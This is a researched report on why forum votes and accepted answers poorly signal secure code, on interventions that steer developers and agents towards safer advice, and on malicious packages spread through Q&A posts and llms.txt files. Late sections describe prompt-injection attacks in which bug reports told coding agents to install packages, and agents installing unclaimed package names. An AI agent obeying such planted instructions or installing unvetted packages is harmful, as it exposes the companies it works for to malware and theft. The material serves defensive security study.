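Certificate questions followed the same pattern. In nine of the 11 that Meng and colleagues examined for security problems, the asker accepted code that skipped the checks, much like `verify=False` in the invoice example. One person said they needed a quick fix for debugging and would not use it in production, and another user replied that such code often ends up there anyway. A third group of questions was about storing passwords. A website should store only a fingerprint of each password, computed with a deliberately slow method, so that a thief who steals the database can test only a few guesses per second. Three of the six accepted answers did not mention slow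 methods. In one thread, commenters told the asker to avoid MD5, a fast and broken method, but the asker insisted that it was the strongest available.

Askers sometimes accept better advice than they requested. One wanted to bypass the certificate check but accepted an answer that explained how to make the program trust the right certificates.

These groups of questions are small, so they illustrate the problem but don't measure it well. Chen and colleagues saw the same problem on a larger scale. Their biggest group of insecure code was 32 near-copies of the empty TrustManager that Fischer and colleagues found in many apps, and askers had accepted 13 of them (41%). The biggest group of secure code was 65 near-copies of a snippet for logging an Android app in to Facebook, and askers had accepted 18 of them (28%). Most of those 65 answers were relevant but didn't solve the asker's problem.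 Askers presumably accepted the insecure code more often because it nearly always makes the error disappear.

Speed may also help an insecure answer get accepted, since a one-line workaround takes less time to write than instructions for installing a certificate. *Knowledge fixation and accretion* (2014), a statistical analysis of all Stack Overflow's data at the time, found that an answer's timing predicts acceptance as strongly as the text features that researchers sometimes associate with quality.

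Accepted answers appear to have remained an unreliable guide to security after 2017. In *Time to Separate from StackOverflow and Match with ChatGPT for Encryption*, Firouzi and Ghafari (2024) examined 400 threads about shared-key encryption in Java, 40% from 2020 or later. In 327 (82%), the question or the accepted answer broke at least one security rule. This figure isn't comparable with the 45%, because it includes faulty code in questions and because the rules forbid CBC, an older encryption mode that is still common.

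### How earlier votes and page position affect later votes

A large number of votes can cancel out individual mistakes if the voters judge independently, but on most sites they can see how others have voted.

In *Social influence bias* (2013), Muchnik, Aral and Taylor tested how existing votes affect later ones. For five months, they randomly gave some comments on a news site similar to Reddit an upvote, gave others a downvote and left the rest alone. Taylor (2013) explains in *Science paper on Social Influence Bias* that they had to randomise because ordinary voting records can't show whether a comment with many upvotes attracts more because people follow the crowd or because the comment is good.

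The experiment covered 101,281 comments. According to MIT News, the next person to see a comment with the extra upvote was 32% more likely to upvote it, and its final rating was 25% higher on average. The extra downvote attracted some further downvotes, but more people added upvotes to correct it, so it had no lasting effect overall.

The researchers found the effect in politics, business, and culture and society, but not in IT. They also didn't study answers that a reader can try out, so the 25% figure shouldn't be applied to programming advice. If the same effect did occur on Stack Overflow, two or three early votes from people whose programs now run could raise an insecure answer's score considerably before anyone who understands certificates arrived.

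On Stack Overflow and its sister sites, votes and acceptance seem to depend more on an answer's position on the page. In *The Myopia of Crowds*, Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues (2016) analysed 23 million votes on 250 of these sites, recording what each answer looked like just before someone voted for it or accepted it. The strongest predictors of the choice were how high the answer stood on the page and its share of the page's words. Both mattered more to askers than to voters. Voters were also more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, which suggests that they treated the tick as a recommendation. The pattern was stronger on pages with many answers.

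Burghardt and colleagues could not completely separate these effects from quality, because good answers tend to rise to the top. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) describes an experiment that did separate them. The researchers paid people to choose between answers on an imitation of the site, where the order was unrelated to quality. A small change in an answer's position could raise its chance of being chosen by up to 30%.

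*Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) used the sites' records to estimate what causes people to vote as they do. It used instrumental variables, a method that requires something that changes one influence, such as an answer's position, but has no other connection to the votes. The estimated effect of position was up to 1.9 times the ordinary statistical estimate, and the effect of an author's gold badges, which the site awards for major achievements, was 1.6 to 2.2 times the ordinary estimate. The effect of early votes was only about half the ordinary estimate. Badges also influenced voters more than the reputation score did.

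None of these studies covered security, but they add to Chen and colleagues' result by showing that a score of 200 doesn't represent 200 separate assessments of the code. Many of the voters saw the answer because it was already near the top.

### Voting rings and other reputation gaming

Some users trade votes. In *Reputation Gaming in Stack Overflow* (2021), Mazloomzadeh, Uddin and colleagues identified six kinds of cheating by reading 1,697 posts from the sites where users discuss how Stack Overflow and its network are run. The most common was the voting ring, a group of users who upvote one another's posts. In one case, students who seemed to come from a single university had created dozens of accounts. They used some to ask poor questions, others to answer them with mostly plagiarised text, and all of them to upvote the posts.

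Accepted answers can be abused in the same way. A user can draw attention to a question by offering a bounty of 50 to 500 of their own points for the best answer. One contributor described answering such a question and hearing nothing for five days. Hours before the deadline, a new user posted nearly the same code with some names changed, and the asker accepted it within minutes. Users also abuse downvotes by targeting the posts of people who have criticised theirs.

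The researchers wrote two programs to find cheats. One flags small groups whose members mostly answer each other, often before anyone else has time to join in. The other flags sudden jumps in a user's reputation. Stack Overflow had already taken points away from about 60 to 80% of the flagged users, which suggests that most of the suspicions were justified but doesn't show how common cheating is. Stack Overflow often punished only one or two members of a suspicious group, and many users who had lost points several times were still active.

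The people in these cases wanted points, but someone who wanted to spread malicious advice could use the same methods. For example, they could ask about the failing invoice download from one account, post the planted certificate file from another, accept that answer and get a few friends to upvote it. Chen and colleagues found nobody who had misled readers deliberately, but they saw no mechanism on the site designed to stop it.

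### Why Stack Overflow stopped pinning accepted answers

Users had been asking Stack Overflow since 2013 to stop placing the accepted answer above better ones. The company agreed in September 2021, saying in its announcement on Meta Stack Exchange that research for its project on outdated answers supported the change. The accepted answer keeps its tick, but its position now depends on its score, as it does for any other answer.

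One objection to unpinning accepted answers was that the asker is most likely to have tried the answer, while other people may upvote code that merely looks convincing. Supporters replied that once the asker's problem is solved, the page mainly serves later visitors. A popular compromise was to use the tick to break ties between answers with equal scores. The company let the other sites in the network choose whether to keep the pin. Ask Ubuntu and Unix & Linux, where people often look for help with configuring servers, removed it, and Super User, which covers computers in general, kept it.

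The change makes most sense as a remedy for outdated advice, because voters can promote a newer answer without the asker's help, though they may be slow to do so. Wilson (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, reviews research that found only about 20% of obsolete answers are ever updated. Wilson also observes that old answers with many upvotes can stay ahead of more accurate ones for some time.

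For insecure advice, the change probably makes little difference, because the old signal had a likelihood ratio of 0.98 and the rank test showed no difference between secure and insecure answers on the new one.

Votes and acceptance both correlate with what people copy. Stack Overflow (2021) recorded every copy that visitors made on its pages over two weeks that spring, when it still pinned accepted answers, and counted more than 40 million. Among answers that were copied at least once, accepted ones averaged 6.5 copies and unaccepted ones averaged 4.8. Visitors also copied more from posts with higher scores. The data can't show whether people followed these signals or copied the answers that worked best.

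### What votes and comments can contribute

Votes still help an agent find answers that work. A page with ten answers may include several irrelevant ones, and trying each takes time. Chen and colleagues examined 103 pairs of repeated answers and found that in 46 of them the code didn't directly answer the question. One user had pasted code without reading the question, and voters gave the answer a score of −1. Burghardt and colleagues suggest that a high score may be a better guide to quality than the accepted-answer tick, because voters seem to rely less on shortcuts than askers do. An agent could reasonably use the score to decide which answer to try first, as long as it runs a security check before keeping the code.

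Unlike votes, comments can identify what is wrong with an answer. *Reading Answers on Stack Overflow Not Enough* gives an example in which an accepted answer had a score of 376, while a comment about a flaw in it had a score of 1,135. An agent that compared only the answers' scores would have missed the higher-scoring comment.

Insecure answers often have no comment warning about them. Of the 32 near-copies of the empty TrustManager, one included its own warning against using the code in production, six had a warning in the comments, and 25 had no warning at all. Commenters earn no reputation for writing warnings, and in Stack Overflow's data, people copied from answers about 35 times as often as from comments.

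*Dicos* (Hong, Woo and Lee, 2021) presents a tool that uses these discussions to find insecure code automatically. It relies on a common sequence in which a commenter points out a flaw, the author corrects the code and the site keeps the old version. In one thread, an author posted a C function that removes spaces from the ends of a piece of text. Commenters warned that it could malfunction if the text was empty or contained certain characters, and the author added checks for both. The uncorrected function had meanwhile ended up in three popular open-source projects, including the Linux kernel, whose developers had already fixed the problem elsewhere in their code.

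Dicos compares the oldest version of an answer with the newest and looks for three signs of a security fix:

- The author removed or changed a call to a function that is easy to misuse.
- The author changed the conditions that decide which parts of the code run.
- The new text or comments contain a suspicious pair of words, such as "fix" and "negative" in the same sentence.

If it finds at least two of these signs, it marks the old code as insecure. The researchers chose the signs by comparing 3,323 fixes for known vulnerabilities with about a thousand ordinary code changes. For example, security-related words appeared in 61% of the descriptions of vulnerability fixes and 11% of the others.

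The researchers ran Dicos on answers about C, C++ and Android. It could assess only the 34% that had been edited, and it flagged 12,458 of those 668,520 answers. The researchers checked 1,388 of the flagged answers by hand and agreed with the tool on 91%. That sample favoured answers with all three signs and answers with many votes, where Dicos did best. Dicos was right about only 81% of the answers picked at random from those with two signs, which make up most of the flagged answers. Weighting each group by its share of the flagged answers gives an overall accuracy of about 82%.

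The claim that Dicos finds 93% of insecure answers is weaker because it depends on a check of 600 of the roughly 656,000 answers that the tool did not flag. The researchers found 15 insecure answers among 200 popular ones with none of the three signs. If the same proportion held for all the unflagged answers, Dicos would have missed nearly 50,000, about four times as many as it flagged. Dicos also did poorly on newer data in Jallow and Bugiel's replication.

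By the time Dicos can flag a piece of code, the author has usually corrected the post, so the tool is most useful for finding copies of the old code. Hong and colleagues searched 2,000 popular C and C++ projects for the flagged code and found some in 151 of them.

Dicos's biggest limitation is that most insecure answers never start a discussion that leads to a fix. The researchers compared their results with 278 insecure Android answers from Fischer and colleagues' work. Only 62 of those answers had any code changes, and Dicos flagged 50 of the 62. The other 216 had no correction for it to detect.

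A language model can use a discussion of insecure code before anyone has corrected the code. *SOSecure* (2025) describes a system that searches Stack Overflow for security discussions and gives them to a model as guidance for repairing code. For the invoice program, such a system might find a comment under another answer that explains what `verify=False` does, even if nobody had objected to the answer the agent copied.

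## Experiments that steered developers towards safer advice

Votes and accepted answers are a poor guide to secure code, so researchers have tried other ways to steer programmers towards it. In three experiments, they restricted what participants could read, put warnings beside insecure snippets, or moved secure pages up the search results. They then checked whether the participants' code worked and whether it was secure.

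### Stack Overflow, official documentation or books

For *You Get Where You're Looking for* (2016), researchers gave 54 people, almost 90% of them students, four small Android programming tasks, with 20 to 30 minutes for each. One group could use only Stack Overflow, another only the official Android documentation, a third only two books, and the fourth any source. Acar, Backes and colleagues (2017) describe the results in a magazine article.

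In one task, which resembled the invoice example, an app had to switch to an encrypted connection, but the certificate check failed because the server's certificate had the wrong name on it. Participants could make an exception for that certificate, which was secure, or have the app accept any certificate, which was not. In the other tasks, they stored a password, opened part of the app to other apps by the same developer, and added a button that dialled a phone number. Every task had both secure and insecure solutions that worked, and the researchers made sure each source contained a secure one. The instructions didn't mention security.

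Two reviewers labelled the working solutions secure or insecure by hand, without an automatic detector, and discussed any disagreements.

| Source allowed | Working solutions | Secure | Insecure | Share secure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Overflow only | 35 | 18 | 17 | 51% |
| Any source | 29 | 19 | 10 | 66% |
| Books only | 37 | 27 | 10 | 73% |
| Official documentation only | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |

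The Stack Overflow group completed 67% of its tasks and the book group 66%, but the documentation group completed only 40%. The documentation group's working code was much more likely to be secure than the Stack Overflow group's. Both differences between these two groups are statistically significant.

The two groups were about the same size, and each produced 18 solutions that were both working and secure, so the documentation didn't help people solve more tasks securely. The Stack Overflow group finished many of the remaining tasks insecurely, while the documentation group mostly left them unfinished.

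People using the documentation could often explain what a secure solution had to do but couldn't write the code. People using Stack Overflow searched for their error message and usually found a snippet that removed it. Some recognised the danger, and one said "I know this is a very bad idea" but used the snippet anyway. Professional programmers wrote working code slightly more often than the others, but their code was no more secure.

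The participants had visited 20 relevant Stack Overflow threads that contained code ready to copy. Ten of these offered only insecure code, and just three of the ten discussed the risks.

The experiment gives only some indication of how many people would switch to safer advice by choice, because just one group could choose its sources and the researchers fixed them for all the other groups. Members of the free-choice group opened more pages of official documentation than of Stack Overflow, but as time ran out they often pasted in a Stack Overflow snippet. Their code was not significantly more secure than the Stack Overflow group's.

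### Should an agent read only official documentation?

A company could similarly restrict an agent to the official documentation for the software it uses. The best argument for this is that 86% of the documentation group's working solutions were secure. The main drawback for people may also matter less for an agent, which doesn't tire of long manuals and is less likely to understand a solution without being able to code it. The book group's results suggest that formal reference material can support working code as well as a forum does.

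*SOSecure* gives a model Stack Overflow discussions about security. In tests, three discussions worked better than one, but results got slightly worse beyond five.

The main argument against the restriction is that manuals leave out problems their authors didn't expect but forum users have actually had. An agent with an unusual error may find nothing in the manual and fall back on what it learned in training, which includes forum code. It would also miss the comments in which forum users point out security flaws. Official documentation has faults too, so the result would still need checking.

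Acar and colleagues recommend improving the documentation. Documentation writers could look for common problems on forums and publish secure code that developers can copy to solve them. The researchers also considered asking Stack Overflow users to rate answers for security, but noted that few users have the expertise and that attackers would have a strong motive to vote for insecure answers.

These results support having an agent check the official documentation first. They only weakly support blocking everything else, because the 86% comes from only 21 solutions, all written by people.

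### Warnings beside insecure snippets

*Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography* (Fischer, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which programmers kept using Stack Overflow, but with modified pages. When a detector classified a snippet as insecure, the page displayed a warning around it, explained which line was dangerous and listed similar snippets that the detector considered secure. If someone copied the insecure snippet anyway, the rest of the page blurred. Recommended snippets had a green box and a message that the system had found no common encryption problems.

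To build the detector, the researchers trained a neural network on 10,558 Stack Overflow snippets that two security experts had labelled by hand. The experts agreed on about 98% of a sample of 200. Unlike the word-based classifier from 2017, the detector starts from a call to a security library and follows the dependencies between lines of code for up to five steps. It can therefore learn the difference between an encryption key produced by a secure random generator and one written into the program.

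On snippets held back from training, the detector's average AUC was 0.992. AUC is the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen insecure snippet as riskier than a randomly chosen secure one, so guessing would score 0.5. It doesn't measure how many false alarms or misses there would be, because that also depends on the rating needed to trigger a warning.

The researchers tested the system on 27 people, mostly students, who had an hour for five tasks. Sixteen saw the modified pages and 11 saw ordinary ones. The warnings made the code more secure and had no significant effect on whether it worked. In the most detailed analysis, the odds that a solution was secure were 3.7 times as high with the warnings. With so few participants, the true figure could plausibly be from 1.4 to 9.4.

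The benefit varied by task:

- **Creating an encryption key:** 85% of solutions were secure with warnings, compared with 40% without.
- **Trusting one particular server's certificate:** 77% were secure with warnings, compared with 33% without.
- **Choosing an encryption method:** 87% were secure with warnings, compared with 82% without.
- **Creating an initialization vector**, a starting value that should be random so that identical messages look different once encrypted: 46% were secure with warnings, not significantly more than without.
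- **Choosing a version of TLS:** 38% were secure with warnings, again not significantly more than without.

The paper reports p-values below 0.001 for the key and certificate tasks, which seem too low. The percentages for the key task are consistent with 11 secure solutions out of 13 with warnings and 4 out of 10 without. The same kind of test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03.

In Fischer and colleagues' experiment, everyone in the warning group saw warnings, yet both groups copied about 27 insecure snippets for every 100 secure ones. On three of the five tasks, however, nobody in the warning group pasted an insecure snippet into their solution. The researchers think the blurred page made people discard what they had just copied and look for something else, though they don't report what share of participants did so. The list of alternatives had little effect. Participants clicked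 on it 22 times and pasted code from it four times, although the detector had found a secure snippet with the same purpose for 99% of the insecure ones.

Some participants ignored the warnings, and every insecure solution in the TLS task came from a snippet clearly marked as insecure. The detector also wrongly recommended some insecure code, which led to four of the insecure initialization vectors. The rest came from participants who had combined parts of two snippets, each correctly marked as secure, into insecure code. Checking each snippet separately can't prevent that mistake, so the finished program also has to be checked.

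Security warnings can also help outside the laboratory. *The Effectiveness of Security Interventions on GitHub* (Fischer, Höbenreich and Grossklags, 2023) analysed the history of more than 50,000 projects and found that GitHub's security alerts, security updates and code scanning all improved security, though by very different amounts.

### A hypothetical detector and its mistakes

On average, the older classifier from 2017 caught 75% of insecure snippets in its published results, and 85% of its warnings were correct. Since 31% of the labelled snippets were insecure, it must have wrongly flagged about 6% of the secure ones.

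Suppose a detector with these error rates checks 2,000 answers, and 45% of them are insecure, as in the sample Chen and colleagues studied.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure answers | 675 | 225 | 900 |
| Secure answers | 66 | 1,034 | 1,100 |
| All answers | 741 | 1,259 | 2,000 |

About 91% of the warnings are correct, but 225 (18%) of the 1,259 answers without a warning are insecure. An agent that picks answers at random and ignores all warnings will use insecure code 45% of the time. If it discards every flagged answer and picks again, the rate falls to 18%. If it follows only half the warnings, the rate is still 35%.

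False alarms become a bigger problem when insecure answers are rare. If only 5% of the 2,000 answers were insecure, the same detector would flag 75 insecure answers and 114 secure ones, so most of its warnings would be wrong and people might learn to ignore them. An agent that obeyed every warning would discard many secure answers, which matters most when a thread has only one answer that works.

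If the detector misses the flaw in a popular snippet, every agent that relies on the detector can make the same mistake.

### Moving secure pages up the search results

Many programmers reach Stack Overflow through a search engine and see the site's warnings only once they arrive. In *Nudging Software Developers Toward Secure Code*, Fischer and Grossklags (2022) explain that most programmers start with Google and follow one of the top results. The two researchers therefore studied whether the order of those results affects security.

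In *The Effect of Google Search on Software Security* (Fischer, Stachelscheid and Grossklags, 2021), 192 programmers searched for help with three of the encryption tasks from the 2019 experiment: choosing a method, creating a key and creating an initialization vector. The top three results received 79% of the clicks. The researchers estimated that about one search in four would show an insecure Stack Overflow page in the top three, while about one in ten would show a secure one.

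The researchers then built a version of Google Search that moved secure Stack Overflow pages up and insecure ones down. It used the experts' labels from 2019 instead of a live detector, and treated a page as insecure if its top answer contained insecure code. This rule could miss an insecure answer further down the page, and the system could not label pages outside the collection.

Pages with "best practice" code that covered the whole task, including steps such as generating a random key, got the highest boost. To find this code, the researchers used software to group similar secure snippets and reviewed one from each group. They then checked more snippets from the groups they had chosen as best practice. Of these, 98% of those for initialization vectors and 81% of those for keys were best practice, and none of the rest were insecure.

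In the main experiment, 218 programmers wrote code for the same three tasks. The researchers randomly assigned 118 of them to the re-ranked search and 100 to ordinary Google results. The table covers the Stack Overflow pages that had a security label.

| | Ordinary results | Re-ranked results |
|---|---|---|
| Pages shown that were insecure | 69% | 17% |
| Pages shown that were secure but incomplete | 31% | 46% |
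| Pages shown that were best practice | 0.4% | 37% |
| Clicks that went to insecure pages | 84% | About 33% |

Re-ranking clearly changed what people read without requiring them to notice it or obey a warning. It had less effect on the code they wrote, and the two groups did not differ significantly in security overall. The benefit appeared only among people who searched a lot. In the re-ranked group, participants who searched more than the median wrote an average of 1.9 secure solutions out of three, compared with 1.6 for those who searched less. In the ordinary group, the average was about 1.6 however much people searched.

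The paper's abstract says that people with the modified search submitted more secure and working solutions, but this advantage appeared only as they searched more. Participants chose how much to search, and the results they saw could have affected that choice. Comparing heavy and light searchers therefore gives weaker evidence than a difference between the two randomly assigned groups would have. Among light searchers, the re-ranked group wrote slightly less working code than the ordinary group. The researchers think this was because the re-ranked group happened to include more people who made little effort.

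The researchers also tried a simpler ranking that moved insecure pages down and sorted the secure ones by votes. On a scale where a perfect order scores 1, it scored 0.86 for putting secure pages first, compared with 0.89 for the full method and 0.45 for Google. Votes can therefore help people choose between secure answers once someone has identified the insecure ones.

### Do agents respond to warnings and rankings?

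No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested agents with forum answers re-ranked for security, or with warnings placed beside insecure forum snippets. Researchers have tested related ideas on AI models.

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, had models play a game that other researchers had designed for people. The player chooses a basket of prizes and can spend points to see what is inside. In some rounds, the game offers one basket as the default. People ended up with the default basket in an estimated 88% of these rounds, while GPT-4o, o3-mini and Claude 3 Haiku chose it essentially every time. Gemini 1.5 Pro always declined the default at first but often picked that basket later. When the game suggested a basket at the start of a round, people took the suggestion 37% of the time, compared with 62% to 99% for the models.

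These results make it plausible that some agents would heed every warning and others none. The models also followed some suggestions that left them worse off, so an agent might trust a false alarm, or an insecure snippet marked with a green tick, just as readily. But the game had nothing to do with security, and the models are now old.

An agent that reads only a page's text won't notice a warning shown as a coloured border or a blurred screen, so the site would have to put the warning in words. But an attacker could put a similar message in a post, such as a claim that a check found no common encryption problems.

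*SOSecure* is the closest test of warnings on a model. After the model writes code, SOSecure shows it security discussions of similar code and asks it to review its work. The researchers tested this method with GPT-4o mini on three collections of flawed programs and compared it with simpler requests. The table shows the percentage of flaws that the model fixed.

| Collection | Asked to find and fix flaws | Also told the type of flaw, with a description | Shown Stack Overflow discussions instead |
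|---|---|---|---|
| SALLM | 49% | 60% | 72% |
| LLMSecEval (Python) | 57% | 70% | 91% |
| LMSys | 38% | 63% | 97% |

The 97% depends heavily on one category of flaw. Of the 240 LMSys programs, 188 had a code injection flaw, often because they ran Flask, a tool for building websites, in a debugging mode meant for development. The model fixed all 188 when it saw the discussions and 68 when it didn't. Of 16 other flaws in this collection that the paper breaks down by type, the model fixed 15 with the discussions, 11 with the basic request and all 16 when told only the type of flaw. A flaw counted as fixed if CodeQL no longer reported it, which doesn't show that the program still worked.

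The model also didn't always follow the comments' recommendations. In one case, it turned off the debugging mode even though the comment it saw praised the mode as useful. Asking the model to review the code alongside a relevant discussion may have helped more than any explicit warning.

*SOSecure*'s timing is useful for agents because it reviews the finished code rather than where it came from. If it finds a relevant discussion, it can help with insecure code that the model learned in training or assembled from two safe snippets. The blurred page in the 2019 experiment also appeared late, after someone had copied the code.

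Other recent work is less similar to the experiments on people. *Inference-Time Safety For Code LLMs Via Retrieval-Augmented Revision* (2026) uses the same approach as *SOSecure* and doesn't treat upvotes as proof that advice is secure. *Give LLMs a Security Course* (2025) ranks and filters security knowledge before giving it to a model but doesn't re-rank forum posts. *RealSec-bench* (2026) tests models with general security guidelines in their instructions, not warnings about particular answers.

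Re-ranking search results may be easier to apply to agents than warnings, because it doesn't depend on the agent heeding a message. But re-ranking works only if the agent searches and favours the top results. An agent that reads all ten results will still see the insecure pages near the bottom.

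## Answers and documentation that name malicious packages

An attacker can post an answer that contains no suspicious code but recommends a malicious package. Official documentation can also send readers to a stranger's package if the company that wrote it got the package name wrong or let the name lapse.

### What happens when someone installs a package

A package is a bundle of code that someone has published for other programmers to use. Requests, the library in the invoice program, is a package, and so is certifi, which holds the list of authorities that Requests trusts. Most Python packages are on the Python Package Index (PyPI), and most JavaScript packages are on npm. These are registries, public collections where anyone can open an account and publish under a name that nobody else is using.

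To install a Python package, a programmer or agent types `pip install` and the package's name. The installer, pip, finds that name on PyPI and downloads the files. It then does the same for the package's dependencies, the other packages it needs, so a single command can bring in code from a dozen authors.

Some packages arrive as source code, and pip prepares them by running a build program supplied by the package's author. *Unfinished Work in Package Security* (Nesbitt, 2026) explains that pip may run this program just to find out what the dependencies are. The program has the same permissions as the person who typed the command, so if that person can read the company's passwords and send files over the internet, the program can too. Other packages arrive ready-made, and their code usually runs when a program first loads them. According to Cisco Talos' *The serpent's tongue*, attacks through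 packages are increasingly common and can begin during installation, without any further action by the victim.

A malicious package is harder to deal with than an insecure snippet. A reviewer who understands certificates can see what is wrong with `verify=False`, but can't tell from a package's name what its code does. Trying the advice is also unsafe, because an agent that installs the package and removes it when it doesn't help has already run the attacker's code.

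Few people would install an unknown package that appeared on PyPI yesterday, but a helpful-looking answer that recommends it gives them a reason to when they are stuck and expect to install something. Good answers often recommend packages too, so a filter can't simply reject every answer that does.

### pytoileur on Stack Overflow

In May 2024, someone used a new Stack Overflow account to recommend a malicious Python package called pytoileur to people who had asked for help with bugs. Sonatype's *PyPI Crypto-Stealer Targets Windows Users, Revives Malware Campaign* (2024) links to three of the posts. The package had nothing to do with the questions, but the malware could have run before anyone who tried it found that it didn't solve their problem.

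Sonatype, which sells tools for screening packages, found pytoileur with its automatic scanner the day the package appeared on PyPI. The publisher had joined PyPI only days earlier and had no other packages there. The package's description was "Cool package." Its hidden code downloaded a Windows program that stole data from web browsers and looked for accounts with services such as Coinbase and PayPal.

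Pytoileur had been downloaded 264 times in about a day when Sonatype alerted PyPI's administrators. OODA Loop's *Cybercriminals Abuse Stack Overflow to Promote Malicious Python Package* gives a later total of 316 and reports that the package's author uploaded a new version after PyPI removed the original. IT Brew's *Malicious Python packages advertised in Stack Overflow, report finds* (2024) links the downloads to the posts, but Sonatype's figures don't show how many came from there. Security scanners, which download new packages automatically, probably made some of the downloads. Sonatype doesn't identify anyone who lost money or say when the posts came down. The Stack Overflow account was about two days old and still promoting the package when Sonatype wrote about it.

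Sonatype also connects pytoileur to a campaign from 2023 and lists 26 packages in all. The publisher of one, gpt-requests, seems to have targeted people who build AI applications.

### The Raydium package on Stack Exchange

A few weeks later, another attacker made a much better attempt on Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. Gelb and Zornstein, researchers at the security company Checkmarx, describe it in *StackExchange Abused to Spread Malicious Python Package That Drains Victims’ Crypto Wallets*, which SC Media's *Attackers exploit StackExchange to load malicious packages to PyPI* dates to 1 August.

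On 25 June 2024, the attacker uploaded a harmless package called spl-types to PyPI. On 3 July, they added versions that contained malware. Under a different username, they published a package named after Raydium, a cryptocurrency exchange that had no official Python library. The Raydium package listed spl-types as a dependency, so anyone who installed it also got spl-types. Someone who read only the Raydium package's own code could have missed the malware.

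The attacker then chose a Stack Exchange thread with thousands of views and posted a detailed answer recommending the package. TechNews Exclusive's *Hackers Distributing Malicious Python Packages via Popular Developer Q&A Platform* describes the thread's subject as swapping currencies on Raydium with Python, so this time the recommendation fitted the question.

The malware collected saved passwords, credit card details, messages and cryptocurrency wallets, and it gave the attacker remote control of the computer. It also sent the attacker screenshots, some of which Gelb and Zornstein obtained. They used one to identify a victim who worked at an IT company, and learned that the victim's Solana cryptocurrency wallet had been emptied soon after the installation. Another screenshot showed a victim's private key, which is all someone needs to take the money in a wallet, next to a Windows antivirus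 scan that had found no threats. Gelb and Zornstein mention many other cases but give no total for the victims or the losses. The answer has since disappeared from the site, according to TechNews Exclusive, but none of these accounts includes the date when it disappeared.

The same method may have worked again later with solana-token, a package that stole programmers' source code. ReversingLabs reports more than 600 downloads and suspects that links on developer sites contributed.

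Gelb and Zornstein describe human victims, but by 2026 attackers were also using posts to get agents to install packages. Krebs on Security (2026) describes an attack that January on Cline, an AI coding tool whose makers used an agent to sort incoming bug reports. The attacker used a report's title to give the agent an instruction to install a package, then used other weaknesses to get malicious code into an official Cline update. According to Hackread's *Agentjacking*, researchers planted fake bug reports with a "Resolution" section in a test that ended in June, and agents at more than 100 companies ran their test package. Both are examples of prompt injection, because the reports contained commands meant for the agents.

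### Unclaimed names in companies' own documentation

An agent that avoids forums can still get a bad package name from a company's official website. Many companies now publish a file called llms.txt, which gives AI models a short summary of the site and links to its most important pages. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, proposed the format in September 2024. Common Crawl's *A Content Analysis of llms.txt Files from the July 2026 Crawl Archive* (2026) examined 584,107 of these files. The files on software companies' sites often include installation instructions.

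Researchers at Pandex, an Israeli startup, checked the files of defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology companies. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes the account of their work in Ars Technica. They scanned 6,214 domains and found 8,265 files, counting a longer version called llms-full.txt that many sites also publish. On 120 sites, or about 2% of the domains, a file pointed to at least one package or web domain that nobody had registered. (Tom's Hardware's *Researchers easily trick Fortune-500 companies' AI agents into running arbitrary code* gives the number of files as 8,565, apparently a typing error.)

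TechRadar's *Top AI tools including Claude, Codex, and Hermes installed suspicious code* lists ordinary reasons why these names can go unclaimed: packages are renamed or abandoned, people make copying mistakes, and AI models write incorrect documentation. Anyone can register an unclaimed name and control what later readers install when they follow the instructions.

The Pandex researchers registered a handful of the names and published harmless packages under them that contacted the researchers' server when someone installed them. Tom's Hardware reports that the first contact came after four minutes. Within an hour, one came from a Fortune 500 company, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and startups. The packages also recorded which program had started each installation, and these programs included agents such as Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Nous Research's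 Hermes. None of the three companies had replied to requests for comment when Ars Technica published its article.

The experiment shows that agents install packages like these, but not how often, because nobody knows how many agents read the same files and installed nothing. Some of the agents that installed a package may have found its name elsewhere or made it up, since models often invent package names, as Unit 42, a security research group, points out. The danger is still real, because the Pandex researchers found one name that someone had already used to distribute malware.

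Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, told Ars Technica that agents "treat vendor docs as ground truth and don't question them". He distinguishes the problem from prompt injection, because the company may have written its instructions in good faith and nobody has tampered with them. In some cases the instructions were correct until the company abandoned a name and someone else took it, after which the same instructions could deliver malware.

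An attacker who gets access to a company's website could also edit its llms.txt file. webhosting.today's *The file nobody watches* (2026) looked at 110 web hosting companies with such a file and found none with a control that would detect a change. That may overstate the problem, since outsiders can't easily tell what a company monitors.

The experiment that favoured official Android documentation didn't test whether the documentation named packages that belong to someone else, which can happen even on a page with excellent code.

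### What four defences would have caught

The table shows how four defences would apply to these cases, assuming each one works as intended and covers dependencies as well as the package the agent asked for.

| Defence | pytoileur | Raydium package | Unclaimed names in llms.txt files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-day wait for each new version | Blocks it long enough for Sonatype's warning | Probably blocks it long enough for a warning | Blocks installations in the first week |
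| List of approved packages and versions | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks them, unless the reviewer trusts the company's page |
| Check of publisher and age | Reveals a new account with one package | Reveals that Raydium didn't publish it | Reveals that the company doesn't own the name |
| Isolated test environment | Limits the theft but may not reveal it | Limits the theft but may not reveal it | Limits what the package can reach |

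### Waiting periods

With a waiting period, the installer rejects any version less than, for example, seven days old. This gives security companies time to find malware before it reaches the user. It would have worked well against pytoileur, which Sonatype caught in about a day. The replacement version would have had its own waiting period.

A waiting period would probably have stopped the Raydium package too. GCVE's *MAL-2024-12336* (2024), an entry for the package in a public database of malicious software, has a publication date of 3 July 2024, the day the malicious versions of spl-types appeared. But the wait has to apply to each version. spl-types had been on PyPI for eight days by then, so a rule based only on when the package first appeared would have let the malware through immediately.

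Waiting is a weaker defence against the names in llms.txt files. It would have blocked the installation that happened after four minutes, but if nobody noticed a malicious package within the week, agents could install it as soon as the wait ended, and the company's own page would still be directing them to it. Some of the unclaimed names were web domains, and a rule about packages doesn't apply when an agent downloads a program directly from a website.

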